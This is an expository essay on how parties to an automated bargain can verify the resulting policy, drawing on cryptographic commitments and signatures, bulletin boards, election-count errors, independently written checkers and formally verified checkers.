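A change of rule can be hard to notice. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an alternative to Nash's, gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. In the reservoir example it also picks 6 and 4. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives an example where the two rules produce different results. The European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1, with payoffs of $1-t$ for the Union and $\sqrt{t}$ for the country, and both get nothing if the talks fail. The Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at about 0.38. If the parties haven't written down which rule they chose, an operator can pick whichever result it prefers and certify it under the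 rule that produces it.

The policy is on the list because the certificate concerns a table of probabilities, while a separate program opens the gates. Publishing the table doesn't prove that this program follows it. If the policy is randomized, a town needs time to notice a departure from the table. For example, if the system plays A half the time instead of 60% of the time, the first town will get water on about 50 of the first 100 days instead of 60, a gap of only about two standard deviations. The parties can do better by agreeing to take each day's random draw from a public source, such as a national lottery. Anyone with the published table can then work out which action the policy called for that day and compare it with the action the program took.

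### From a file to a signed record

The parties start by agreeing on a single file format. It should allow only one way of writing each number, such as a fraction in lowest terms, and should list states, actions and parties in a fixed order. It should also have no optional fields, because two programs that fill in a missing value differently will check different problems while reading the same file.

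Each party then computes a *hash* of its file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A party that publishes the hash can't later swap the file for another.

A plain hash may not keep the file secret, though. If a rival knows everything in the file except a disagreement utility, which it expects to be a whole number from 0 to 100, it can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The party therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. The result is a *commitment*, which fixes the content without revealing it. To open the commitment, the party publishes the file and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash.

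Secrecy at this stage matters even for parties that don't mind publishing their utilities in the end. If submissions were public as they arrived, the last party to submit could adjust its numbers to everyone else's. With commitments, all parties fix their numbers first and open them together. (Parties that never want to open their files need zero-knowledge proofs over the committed inputs.)

Next, each party adds a *digital signature*. The party signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify the signature. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature on a different file. The party should sign its commitment together with the date of the negotiation and a hash of the world model. The date stops the operator from reusing the party's submission from an earlier year. The hash of the world model ties the rewards to the states and actions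 the party wrote them for.

Signatures matter more here than the comparison with elections might suggest. A voter whose vote has been altered has good reason to complain. But when the operator raises the second town's disagreement utility to 2, the second town gains a unit of utility, so the first town can't count on it to object. With signatures, the operator can't make this change without the second town's private key. The second town can still sign the higher number itself, but then it is misreporting its position under its own name, and the operator hasn't tampered with the entry.

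The operator then posts the signed submissions on a *public board*, which *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes as an append-only log that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. The operator also posts the world model, the roster, the rule, the policy and the certificate there.

Finally, the checker should read those files directly. It recomputes every hash, verifies every signature against the roster, builds the problem from the signed files and only then runs the five steps. If it reads a merged file prepared by the operator instead, the parties must also trust the merging. This can go wrong even when nobody is cheating, as when Philipp's logic solver produced valid proofs of the wrong problem.

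### Individual and universal checks

We can use research on elections to organize these tests. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) explains how voters can check an election without trusting the officials, the software or the hardware. It divides the task into three parts, each with a counterpart in bargaining.

- *Cast as intended.* The voter gets evidence that the encrypted ballot contains the right choice. A party has to establish that the file it signs expresses what it wants.
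- *Recorded as cast.* The voter looks for the encrypted ballot on a public list. A party looks for its own commitment and signature on the board.
- *Counted as recorded.* Anyone can confirm that the result follows from the published ballots. In bargaining, anyone can run the checker on the published files.

In Keeler and Smyth's terms, an election has *individual verifiability* if a voter can check that the system has collected their ballot, and *universal verifiability* if anyone can check that the outcome matches the collected ballots. Checks on a bargained policy can be divided the same way. Only the party concerned can make an *individual check*, because only that party knows what it submitted or meant to submit. A *universal check* uses published data, so anyone can make it on everyone's behalf. Running the five steps and verifying the signatures are both universal checks. Once the files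 are open, a town that lacks the staff for these checks can leave them to a newspaper or a university, but only the town can confirm that its disagreement utility should be 2.

Benaloh and colleagues explain that in an election, it is usually enough for a tiny fraction of voters to check, provided the system can't predict who will. Rausch, Huber and Küsters (2025) quantify this for their own voting system in *Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board*. If each voter checks with probability $p$, more than $k$ changes to the votes go unnoticed with probability at most about $(1-p)^{k+1}$. When one voter in ten checks, 44 changes go unnoticed at most about 1% of the time.

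This result doesn't help much with a bargain between two or three parties, because changing one entry is enough to move the reservoir outcome from 6 and 4 to 5 and 5. With $k = 0$, the bound is $1-p$, which is 90% if a party checks only one time in ten. Every party therefore has to check its own entry every time. Benaloh and colleagues likewise note that the ability to verify an election adds nothing if nobody uses it.

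Missing submissions are easier to detect in bargaining than in voting. When a ballot is missing from the list, only the voter knows whether they abstained or someone dropped the ballot. Rausch and colleagues therefore require a reliable channel for complaints, separate from the board, because an operator who can suppress complaints can drop votes freely. A bargain has a fixed roster and every party on it must submit, so anyone can see when a file is missing. A party may still need an outside channel to object that the board shows an old version of its file.

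It also needs evidence, since an operator could face false accusations. Some voting systems give the voter a signed receipt, but Benaloh and colleagues warn that a machine rigged to discard certain votes could print invalid signatures on their receipts. A party that accepts a signed receipt from the operator should therefore verify the signature immediately.

### Showing everyone the same record

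If the operator controls the board, the result can be wrong even when all individual and universal checks pass. Suppose the submissions are unsigned. The operator shows the first town a file in which the second town's disagreement utility is 2, and the second town a file in which the first town's is 0. Both altered problems have the same solution, 5 and 5, and the same policy, which plays A half the time. Each town finds its own entry intact and sees a valid certificate for the policy the system runs. The towns would discover the fraud only by comparing their files.

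Security researchers call this a *split-view attack*. Signatures prevent the version just described, as long as each town has the other's genuine public key, but they don't help if the operator shows different parties different rosters. Rausch and colleagues give an example with five voters, in which A, B and C want option X, and D and E want option Y. The board shows A a list of eligible voters containing only A, D and E. It shows B a list of B, D and E, and everyone else a list of C, D and E. Every ballot is genuine and every voter finds their own vote in the count, yet Y wins two to one on each list. An operator of a bargaining system could likewise show each party a roster that leaves out its allies. A dishonest party could also help the operator by signing two versions of its submission, one for each audience.

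The parties must compare their records without going through the operator. *Fortress* (2026), which concerns online services whose users want to audit the server, explains that if all messages between users pass through the server, it can alter them to hide a discrepancy. Signed messages would solve this if the users had each other's genuine public keys, but the usual way to distribute keys relies on a log that shows everyone the same record, which is the property the users are trying to check. *Gyokuro* (2026), which deals with private database lookups, notes that any defense against split views needs something outside the server, such as independent monitors, direct exchanges between users or a blockchain.

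Such exchanges can work in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the signed credentials websites use to prove their identity. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), if clients pass a log's signed snapshots to an honest monitor, the monitor can detect a log operator who shows different versions of it to different people.

Designers of voting systems long assumed a bulletin board would be available. *A Peered Bulletin Board for Robust Use in Verifiable Voting Systems* (2014) quotes the view that "we don't know how to build a secure bulletin board" and reports that no implementation was generally available. *vVote* (2014) describes a system designed for elections in the Australian state of Victoria. The board publishes its contents about once a day, and the organizers announce a hash of them separately, in a newspaper or on the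 radio. Anyone can check their downloaded copy against that hash.

*Fixing the Achilles Heel of E-Voting* (Hirschi, Schmid and Basin, 2020) later found attacks through the board on three voting systems, Belenios, Civitas and Helios, whose earlier security analyses had assumed an ideal board. It also presented a replacement board, with a machine-checked proof, that works if enough of its servers are honest. Rausch and colleagues designed a system that doesn't need honest servers. A dishonest board can still show people different records, but doing so leaves cryptographic evidence that identifies a culprit, and anyone who verifies the election then rejects the result. This protects people from accepting a false outcome, but the operator can still fail to produce a correct one.

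A small group of parties can use a simpler method than a national election would need. Before the optimizer runs, each party downloads the full set of inputs, including the roster, and signs one hash of the whole set. The checker accepts only if every party on the roster has signed the same hash. The representatives can exchange public keys in person and read the hash's 64 characters aloud over the telephone. They can rely on the treaty or contract that set up the negotiation to establish who belongs on the roster. After the optimizer runs, they compare a hash of the policy and certificate in the same way.

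Requiring every signature lets any party block the process by refusing to sign. This would be unacceptable in an election, where one voter could stop the count. In bargaining, as Kıbrıs notes, each party can already bring about the disagreement outcome by disagreeing, so the requirement adds little to its power. With thousands of parties, unanimity becomes impractical and the group again needs a trustworthy board.

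### From wishes to numbers

A signature shows that a town submitted certain numbers, but not that those numbers express what the town wants. Most people will need software to produce them. Elections have a smaller version of this problem, because a voter can't see whether the machine has encrypted the right choice. Benaloh and colleagues describe a remedy in which the voter can request any number of encrypted ballots but casts only one. The machine must open the others, and because it isn't told in advance which one will be cast, encrypting the wrong choice always risks exposure. A party could test its software the same way, by entering made-up preferences alongside its real ones and having an independent program decode the results.

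Such a test catches software that garbles its input, but it doesn't catch a party's own mistakes in that input. A reward function for 100 states and ten actions has 1,000 entries, far more than a ballot that records one choice from a short list. A party can also rank the outcomes correctly and still submit the wrong function. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the candidate country always prefers a higher tariff, whether its payoff is $t$ or $\sqrt{t}$, but the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2 in the first case and at 1/3 in the second. The two functions differ only in the country's attitude to risk, so officials who chose between them casually could end up with a tariff a third lower.

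A party can check its payoff numbers by working out which choices they imply. A payoff of $\sqrt{t}$ implies that the country is indifferent between a certain tariff of 1/4 and a coin toss between tariffs of 0 and 1. With a payoff of $t$, the certain tariff would have to be 1/2. If officials find the implied choice absurd, they know the file is wrong before they sign it.

The same sensitivity gives parties a reason to lie. A country whose true payoff is $\sqrt{t}$ can report $t$ and raise the tariff from 1/3 to 1/2. Kıbrıs cites a general result that each side does best under the Nash rule by appearing as tolerant of risk as it can, provided everyone knows how both sides rank the outcomes. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that when people divide items by the Nash rule, a person can sometimes gain by misreporting, even if each person values every item at either 1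 or 0. Commitments and signatures hold parties to what they submitted, but nobody else can see whether it was true.

### From a high-level model to the checker's arrays

The world model has a similar gap, because the checker reads arrays in which actions are just numbers. Suppose both towns write their rewards assuming that action 1 releases water to the first town, but the control software connects action 1 to the second town's gate. The optimizer certifies a policy that chooses action 1 with probability 0.6. All the signatures and hashes are valid, but the towns receive 4 and 6 instead of 6 and 4. The record therefore has to include the physical meaning of each action number, and someone has to test the connection at the gates.

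Larger models add more steps. Engineers usually describe a system in a compact form, and software then rewrites it into something the optimizer can handle. AI agents now do some of this rewriting, and their mistakes can look like successes, because a model that has lost a constraint is often easier to solve. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for this step that covers linear optimization problems in which some variables may have to be whole numbers. The checker reads the original model, the rewritten one and a certificate, and needs no information about how the agent produced the new version.

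The certificate has to give a method for turning every feasible solution of either model into a feasible solution of the other that is no worse. The two models then have the same optimal value, and the methods turn each optimal solution of one into an optimal solution of the other. Their sets of solutions need not match. In one of the paper's examples, goods must pass through two links in a row, where the first costs 1 to open and the second costs 2. An agent replaces the two decisions with a single decision to open both for 3. The new model has no option to open only one link, but RPX accepts the change because opening only one would waste money without letting any goods through.

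Bai and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite all 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection, and RPX certified a rewritten version of each. The largest original model had about 1.4 million variables. Half of the checks took less than about a third of a second, and the slowest took 58 seconds. The largest certificate was just over a gigabyte.

The tests of what RPX rejects matter more for tying a certificate to its input. Bai and colleagues damaged small valid certificates in 49 ways, producing 12,544 invalid ones, and RPX rejected them all. They also reassigned the 240 valid certificates to the wrong pairs of models, and RPX rejected all of those. In another 50,000 trials with random changes to certificate files, RPX accepted 152 altered certificates, and independent inspection found that all 152 were valid. These are good results, but tests can't rule out every bug in the 3,893-line program,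 and nobody has yet verified it mechanically.

RPX compares only a single objective, such as the sum of the towns' utilities, so it would need a stronger criterion before parties to a bargain could rely on it. Always playing A and always playing B both give a sum of 10, so a rewritten model could swap the towns' shares and still pass. For bargaining, conversion between the original and rewritten models would have to leave every party at least as well off in both directions. Two models that meet this condition have the same Pareto-optimal utilities and, if they have the same disagreement point, the same Nash solution.

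Neither version of the test checks whether a model faithfully translates the original description in ordinary language, which Bai and colleagues say needs separate validation. If the models arrive as text files, the program that reads them also has to be correct. According to Bai and colleagues' comparison, other tools have different gaps. EquivaMap tests a conversion only on an optimal solution computed by a solver. FLARE proves general theorems about families of models in the proof assistant Lean, but connecting them to a particular numerical model is a separate step. SOVER verifies a conversion but depends on a language model to extract it.

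The parties can narrow the remaining gap by having two teams independently translate the same written description, then comparing the resulting models with a checker of this kind. If the models don't match, either one team has made a mistake or the description is ambiguous, and the parties can resolve the discrepancy before they sign. Matching models can still be wrong if both teams misread the text in the same way.

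## Separately written checkers and what they catch

A party can avoid trusting anyone else's checker by writing its own. The parties agree on a public specification, which sets out the file format, the five steps and the tolerance. Each party, or a university or firm it chooses, then writes a program from that document, and the policy takes effect only if every program accepts the certificate. The five steps need only arithmetic on fractions, so the core of such a program takes perhaps a hundred lines, plus code for reading files and verifying signatures.

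The best evidence on what separately written checkers catch comes from elections, where researchers have repeatedly rewritten official vote-counting programs and compared the results. The comparison with bargaining is imperfect because a vote count has no certificate, so the researchers had to repeat the whole calculation, and because electoral law is vaguer than the five steps.

### The New South Wales count

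In the 2012 council elections in New South Wales, Australia, voters ranked the candidates. A candidate who reached a set number of votes, the quota, won a seat, and votes above the quota passed to the voters' next choices. A computer counted the votes and chose at random which ballots to pass on.

In *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (2016), Conway, Blom and colleagues wrote their own counting program from the electoral commission's published specification. They had the ballot data and the official tallies for each stage of the count, but not the official source code. Because the count includes random draws, they ran each contest a million times.

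Their results for the town of Griffith didn't match the official ones. When a candidate passed the quota, the random draw was supposed to use only the ballots from the transfer that put the candidate over it. Paul Rossetto passed the quota with 99 votes from a candidate who had just dropped out, but the official program also drew on 83 votes that Rossetto had received earlier. Most of the extra votes helped Alison Balind, who was slightly behind Rina Mercuri for the last seat, and Balind won it. The researchers calculated that the error cut Mercuri's chance of winning from 91% to about 10%.

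The mistake was already in the specification. One passage gave the correct rule, but the program-like instructions right after it contradicted it. When Conway and colleagues followed those instructions, their results closely matched the official ones. If they had worked only from the instructions, two separately written programs would have agreed on the wrong answer.

An expert in vote counting had certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company had certified that the software matched the specification, but both missed the problem. Conway and colleagues noticed the contradiction only after spending days trying to reconcile their figures with the commission's.

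The discovery came years too late for Mercuri to challenge the result. According to The Area News' *Mercuri robbed*, the commission corrected the software and apologized to the candidates, but challenges had been due within three months of the election. After the 2015 state election, the commission released the ballot data only after the deadline, so nobody could use a recount to dispute the result. Conway and colleagues were able to check the 2016 council elections in time. They found two new errors, one in breaking three-way ties and one in rounding, which had affected four steps in the counts. They reported the errors within a week but got no meaningful response. They thought the same candidates would have won without the errors, but couldn't confirm it without the source code.

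Parties to a bargain can avoid this problem by agreeing that the objection period starts only when the operator has published every file the checkers need, and that the policy takes effect only after the period ends.

Approving software in advance also can't catch errors that enter later. South Australia's electoral commission declared the wrong winners for two council seats in 2022 because someone entered a wrong setting in the counting software. InDaily's *Councillors ‘incorrectly’ elected after computer error* (2023) reports that the commission found the mistake about a year later, while preparing for a court case about a different council. A separate program might catch such errors if it runs on the final files with its own settings.

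### When both programs follow the rules

Two careful teams can disagree without either making a mistake if the rule they are implementing is ambiguous. Conway and Teague (2021) examined how the Australian Electoral Commission counts Senate votes in *Corrections to the AEC's counting code*. In a special count for South Australia, three candidates remained for one seat. When the last-placed candidate was eliminated, McEwen led Gichuhi by 54,099 votes to 52,482. The law doesn't make clear whether the count ends there or only after the eliminated candidate's votes have been transferred to the other two. The commission transferred the votes, and Gichuhi won by 69,442 to 65,841. Under the other reading, McEwen would have won.

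Conway and Teague advise settling such questions before an election, when nobody knows which side the answer will favor. They add that almost any clear rule would do, as long as it is fixed in advance.

The five steps reduce the room for interpretation but don't eliminate it. Suppose the specification leaves open whether each day's reward arrives at the start or end of the day. In the reservoir example, a team that assumes the start uses daily weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and its checker accepts the policy that plays A with probability 0.6. A team that assumes the end uses 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This halves every utility but leaves the disagreement point at $(2, 0)$, so the Nash solution plays A with probability 0.7. The second team's checker therefore rejects the first team's policy, and the first town has reason to prefer the second team's reading.

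### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each checker accepts a false certificate with probability $p$. If $k$ checkers fail independently, they all accept it with probability $p^k$. For $p = 0.01$, using three checkers instead of one reduces the risk from one in a hundred to one in a million.

Now suppose there is also a probability $q$ that all the authors misread the specification in the same way. The probability that every checker accepts becomes

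$$q + (1-q)\,p^k.$$

This risk never falls below $q$, however many checkers the parties add. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the risk with three checkers is about a thousand times higher than in the first calculation.

A checker can also reject a valid certificate. If each of $k$ checkers does so independently with probability $r$, the probability that at least one does is $1-(1-r)^k$. For $r = 0.01$, this is 3% with three checkers and 18% with twenty. The parties could let a majority decide instead, but they would lose much of the protection against false acceptance. The table assumes that $p$ and $r$ are both 1%.

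| Rule | False acceptance, independent errors | False acceptance with $q = 0.1\%$ | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Three checkers, all must accept | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Three checkers, majority decides | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.03% |

Requiring every checker to accept the policy is the better rule for a bargain, because a wrongly accepted policy can harm a party for years, while a false alarm does little harm if the parties can resolve it quickly.

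### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

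Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The figures for single pairs are worse. One program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 97 tests, and a program from the University of Virginia failed on 94 of those. A checker can only accept or reject, so two checkers that fail on the same input always give the same wrong answer. If these two programs had been checkers, comparing their outputs would have exposed the Irvine program's error on only three of the 97 tests.

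Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when testing whether three points lie on a line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

Today a party would probably ask an AI system to write its checker. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. These programs were better than the students', and 27 of the 48 never failed in a million tests. But two or more failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected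 if their failures were independent.

Many of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and each failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues also trace some failures to an ambiguity about angles in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had believed that the specification caused none of the shared faults in their experiment.

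When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and used the majority output, the average number of failures per million tests still fell from 387 to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of majority voting is lost when programs fail on the same inputs. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27%. Changing the prompt had little effect. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values. Most of the twelve models were small or already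 outdated, so current ones would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still overlap.

These experiments probably understate the risk from a dishonest operator, because they used random tests. If every checker has the same flaw, an operator who knows about it can build a certificate that exploits it every time, even if a random input would trigger it only once in a million tries. Checkers with different flaws offer more protection than their failure rates suggest, because the operator needs a single certificate that fools all of them, and one may not exist.

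The parties can make their programs more different by using different methods. One program might ignore the published $V$. It would take the weights $w_i$, use a standard method for MDPs with a single reward function to compute the largest weighted reward that any policy can collect, and test whether this exceeds $n + \sum_i w_i d_i$. This takes longer than the five steps, but a mistake in the code for testing $V$ can't affect it, though a misread discount factor still could.

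Different compilers and code libraries are useful too. Conway and colleagues describe a bug in the Australian Capital Territory's vote-counting program, where one variable was never given a starting value. Different compilers filled in opposite values, which could change an election result. Parties that run identical source code through the same compiler would never notice such a bug.

### Settling a disagreement

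When one checker accepts a certificate and another rejects it, the second can report which line failed. Anyone can then work through that line by hand, so the parties don't have to compare the programs.

Suppose the operator publishes the policy that favors the first town, playing A with probability 0.8, together with the value $V = 2$. The weights are 1/6 and 1/2. The first town's checker has a bug in its loop and tests only action A:

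$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \approx 1.83 \le 2.$$

Step 5 allows $V$ to be as large as 2.33, so this checker accepts. The second town's checker rejects the certificate and names action B:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 3.5 > 2.$$

The certificate is invalid, and nobody has to trust the second town or its programmers to see it.

In a model with 100 states, such a line needs about 100 multiplications, which a clerk can do in a spreadsheet. Failures in the other steps are equally easy to locate. If step 1 fails, the checker reports either a state where the probabilities don't add up to 1 or a state and a party whose value is wrong. If step 2 fails, it reports a party. Step 5 is a single comparison.

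If the line does hold, the program that rejected it has a bug, which its owner has to fix. If people can't agree on what the line should contain, as with rewards at the start or end of the day, the specification is ambiguous and the parties have to settle its meaning. They can tell which problem they have without reading any code.

The New South Wales researchers had no such shortcut and had to compare their results with the official tallies stage by stage. The random draws made this harder, because a candidate can lose through bad luck as well as through an error. In the Mosman council election, one candidate lost despite a 96.8% chance of winning, and the software error did not cause the loss. An optimizer may also make random choices during its search, but the five steps always give the same result for the same files.

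This arrangement also protects parties that have no checker of their own, because a single party with a correct checker can expose a false certificate if it has the published files and can reach the others.

### When every checker wrongly accepts

When a checker accepts a policy, it doesn't single out a line for people to recompute. It reports only that all the inequalities hold, and a problem with 100 states and ten actions has 1,000 of them in step 4 alone. If the second town's program had the same bug as the first town's, both would accept the skewed policy and nobody would have a reason to look at action B. To find the mistake, someone would have to read the code or recheck every line by other means.

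Researchers at the Australian National University found such a bug in the Capital Territory's vote-counting program, a loop error that caused failures with either only even or only odd numbers of candidates. They found it only days before the program was to be used in a live televised count.

Ordinary testing catches only some faults. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program used a wrong index in a list of coordinates and failed 1,297 times in a million tests. A program with that failure rate has a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests, as this one did.

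Tests with deliberately false certificates are more useful. A party can take a valid certificate, lower $V$ in one state or change one probability, confirm by hand that the result is invalid, and see whether the other parties' programs reject it. Bai and colleagues tested RPX this way with thousands of damaged certificates. Each party should keep some of its test files secret until the others have finished their programs, so that nobody can write a program just to pass the known tests. These tests cover only mistakes that somebody thought of, whereas a mathematical proof about the program can cover every input.

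### Outside verification of auctions and large optimization results

Governments that auction radio frequencies have a problem similar to the one in bargaining. Telephone companies bid on packages of licenses, and an optimizer finds the combination of bids with the highest total value and calculates the prices. The Smith Institute, a British mathematical consultancy, has checked the algorithms behind 30 such auctions for regulators in ten countries, according to Leese's *Spectrum Awards*. It analyzed the test results by hand at first, but had to automate the work as the auctions grew larger.

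For two Canadian auctions, the Smith Institute wrote what it calls a shadow implementation, a separate program that calculated the winners and prices from the auction rules and as many as several thousand bids. A different company had supplied the official auction software. The institute combined its program with checks based on the mathematical theory of optimization, according to its *How did ISED ensure auction integrity?* In Austria in 2024, it compared allocations and prices with its own calculations after every round of the live auction, according to its *Verifying Austria’s €24.7m spectrum auction*.

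The closest thing to a certificate comes from Britain's 2013 auction of 4G frequencies. In *Verifying algorithms*, the firm says it prepared a "report on correctness", which gives a mathematical proof of the result and lets interested parties verify it themselves afterward. This shows that an auctioneer can have a proof produced for a real, high-value allocation.

But the regulators, not the bidders, hired the firm. The UK National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction lessons learned* (2015) refers to it as the consultants of Ofcom, the regulator that ran the auction. In bargaining terms, the operator chose and paid for the checker. Most descriptions of the work also come from the firm, which has an interest in presenting it well. A group of parties could hire such a firm jointly, under a contract requiring it to report to all of them, or each could hire its own.

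An outside checker needs the rules and the bids. The BidStats contract notice for a later Ofcom auction, *User Acceptance and Accuracy Testing for Electronic Clock Auction System*, provides for testing against the published rules, with online access to the auction system. The Canadian government promised in Industry Canada's *700 MHz Spectrum Auction FAQs* (2014) to publish every bid with the bidder's name, but only after the results were final. A losing bidder could then use those data to repeat the calculation, but it might be too late to challenge the result.

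Mathematicians have gone further and published everything an outsider needs to check that a solution is optimal. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. In 2005 and 2006, a team solved a case with 85,900 "cities" from the design of a computer chip. The computation took more than 136 years of processor time, so hardly anyone could repeat it. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) released a certificate and a checker that took about 569 hours on one computer, roughly two thousand times less than the original computation.

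The certificate works like the cap in the five steps, except that it bounds the answer from below. It divides all possible tours into groups and lists numbers that prove a minimum length for each group. The published tour is 142,382,641 long, and the checker confirms that every tour in every group is longer than 142,382,640. Since all lengths are whole numbers, no shorter tour exists. The compressed certificate is only 8.1 megabytes.

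Four of the checker's seven authors had written the solver, and a fifth had written the program that first found the tour, so a misunderstanding on their part could have affected both the result and the checker. The certificate is public, so an outsider can write another checker, but that is a lot of work. The original has 6,646 lines, partly because it has to verify several families of inequalities specific to the traveling salesman problem. Nearly all of its running time goes into 826 inequalities that fit none of those families. The five-step check has no such special cases, so it is far more realistic for each party to write its own.

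## Checkers proved correct in a proof assistant

Separately written checkers protect a party only if their authors make different mistakes. The parties can get stronger protection by proving that a checker accepts only true claims, for every possible input. They can then share one program, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. Long proofs can contain mistakes too, so people write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean that checks every step.

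### The theorem a party needs

Let $x$ be the problem (the MDP, the reward functions, the disagreement point and the tolerance $\epsilon$), $\pi$ the published policy and $c$ the certificate. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies for that MDP, including those that use memory or chance. For the five-step checker $C$, a party would want the following to hold for all $x$, $\pi$ and $c$:

$$\begin{aligned} C(x,\pi,c)=\text{accept}\;\Longrightarrow\;& \pi\in\Pi,\quad U_i(\pi)>d_i \text{ for every party } i, \text{ and}\\ & \prod_i\bigl(U_i(\pi')-d_i\bigr)\le(1+\epsilon)^n\prod_i\bigl(U_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr)\\ & \text{for every } \pi'\in\Pi \text{ with } U_i(\pi')\ge d_i \text{ for every } i. \end{aligned}$$

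If the checker accepts, then $\pi$ is a valid policy, every party gains from it, and no alternative acceptable to all parties has a product of gains more than $(1+\epsilon)^n$ times that of $\pi$.

Nobody can prove this for a faulty checker, because it would be false. A checker that skips the test on probabilities in step 1 accepts a "policy" with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, which is not in $\Pi$, so any attempted proof will fail there. A proof would also fail for the first town's checker, whose loop tested only action A.

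The definition of $\Pi$ needs as much care as the code. If $\Pi$ contained only policies that repeat one action forever, a checker could satisfy the theorem and still accept action C from the earlier example, even though a mixture of A and B beats it.

The parties may prefer to prove the stronger proportional fairness condition, which limits the sum of ratios to $(1+\epsilon)n$, because it also protects each party's gain.

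A program that rejects everything satisfies the theorem too, so the parties also need a proof that the checker accepts every certificate that meets the five conditions.

### Kernels and the de Bruijn criterion

A proof assistant is a large program and may have bugs. Isabelle limits their effect with a small *kernel* that implements the rules of logic, and the rest of the system can create a theorem only by calling the kernel. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) explain in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* that bugs in the surrounding tools can't lead to invalid proofs, only to error messages when the kernel rejects a step.

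The *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is stricter. It requires that a proof assistant be able to write out its proofs in full, in a form that a small independent program can check. A party that distrusts the kernel can then write its own proof checker, just as it can write its own checker for the policy. The full proof serves as a certificate, so the party doesn't have to trust the tools that search for it any more than it has to trust the optimizer.

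A second kernel is worth having if someone with a stake in the outcome supplied the proof, because they could look for a bug in the first kernel and write a false proof that exploits it. An honest author is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident.

### The LEDA checkers

The developers of LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, long believed that their checkers were too simple to need a proof. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) recount in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* that Mehlhorn and a colleague tried to verify some of the checkers around 2000 and failed. A larger group succeeded between 2011 and 2014.

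*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) splits the task into two proofs. The first shows that the program's code accepts exactly when the witness meets the stated conditions, and the second shows mathematically that these conditions make the answer correct. For the five-step check, the first proof would deal with loops and arrays, and the second with the chain of inequalities that ends in the comparison of geometric and ordinary means.

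The work showed that LEDA's checker for the pairing problem never tested whether the published pairs were edges of the graph. Suppose a graph's only edges join vertex K to L, M and N. Every pair has to include K, so the largest pairing has one pair. Now label K and L with 1, and M and N with 0. Every edge touches a vertex labeled 1, so the two vertices with that label give an upper bound of two pairs. If a program publishes the pairs K–M and L–N, the flawed checker accepts them as optimal, although no edge joins L and N. A bargaining checker would make the same mistake if it accepted a policy that chooses an action in a state where the system can't take it.

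The corrected checker has 124 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 263 lines of annotations in the code for VCC, an automatic verifier, and 560 lines in Isabelle. Across three checkers, Alkassar and colleagues wrote an average of 6.7 lines of annotation and proof for each line of code. At that rate, the hundred-line core of the five-step check would need about 670 lines, plus a theory of MDPs to build on. People wrote all the lines behind those figures themselves. ARIA's program now includes plans for AI systems to write such proofs, which a kernel checks the same way whoever writes them.

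Proving that the pairing checker added correctly was much easier than proving that its sums never exceeded the largest number the computer could store. A checker that uses fractions of unlimited length avoids that problem but can still run out of memory.

Two details of the LEDA work would matter more in bargaining. First, the guarantee covers only well-formed inputs, such as graphs without duplicate edges, and the checker may do anything on other inputs. That is reasonable when users supply their own graphs, but in bargaining the operator assembles the input. The theorem should therefore cover every input, and the checker has to test whether the input is well-formed.

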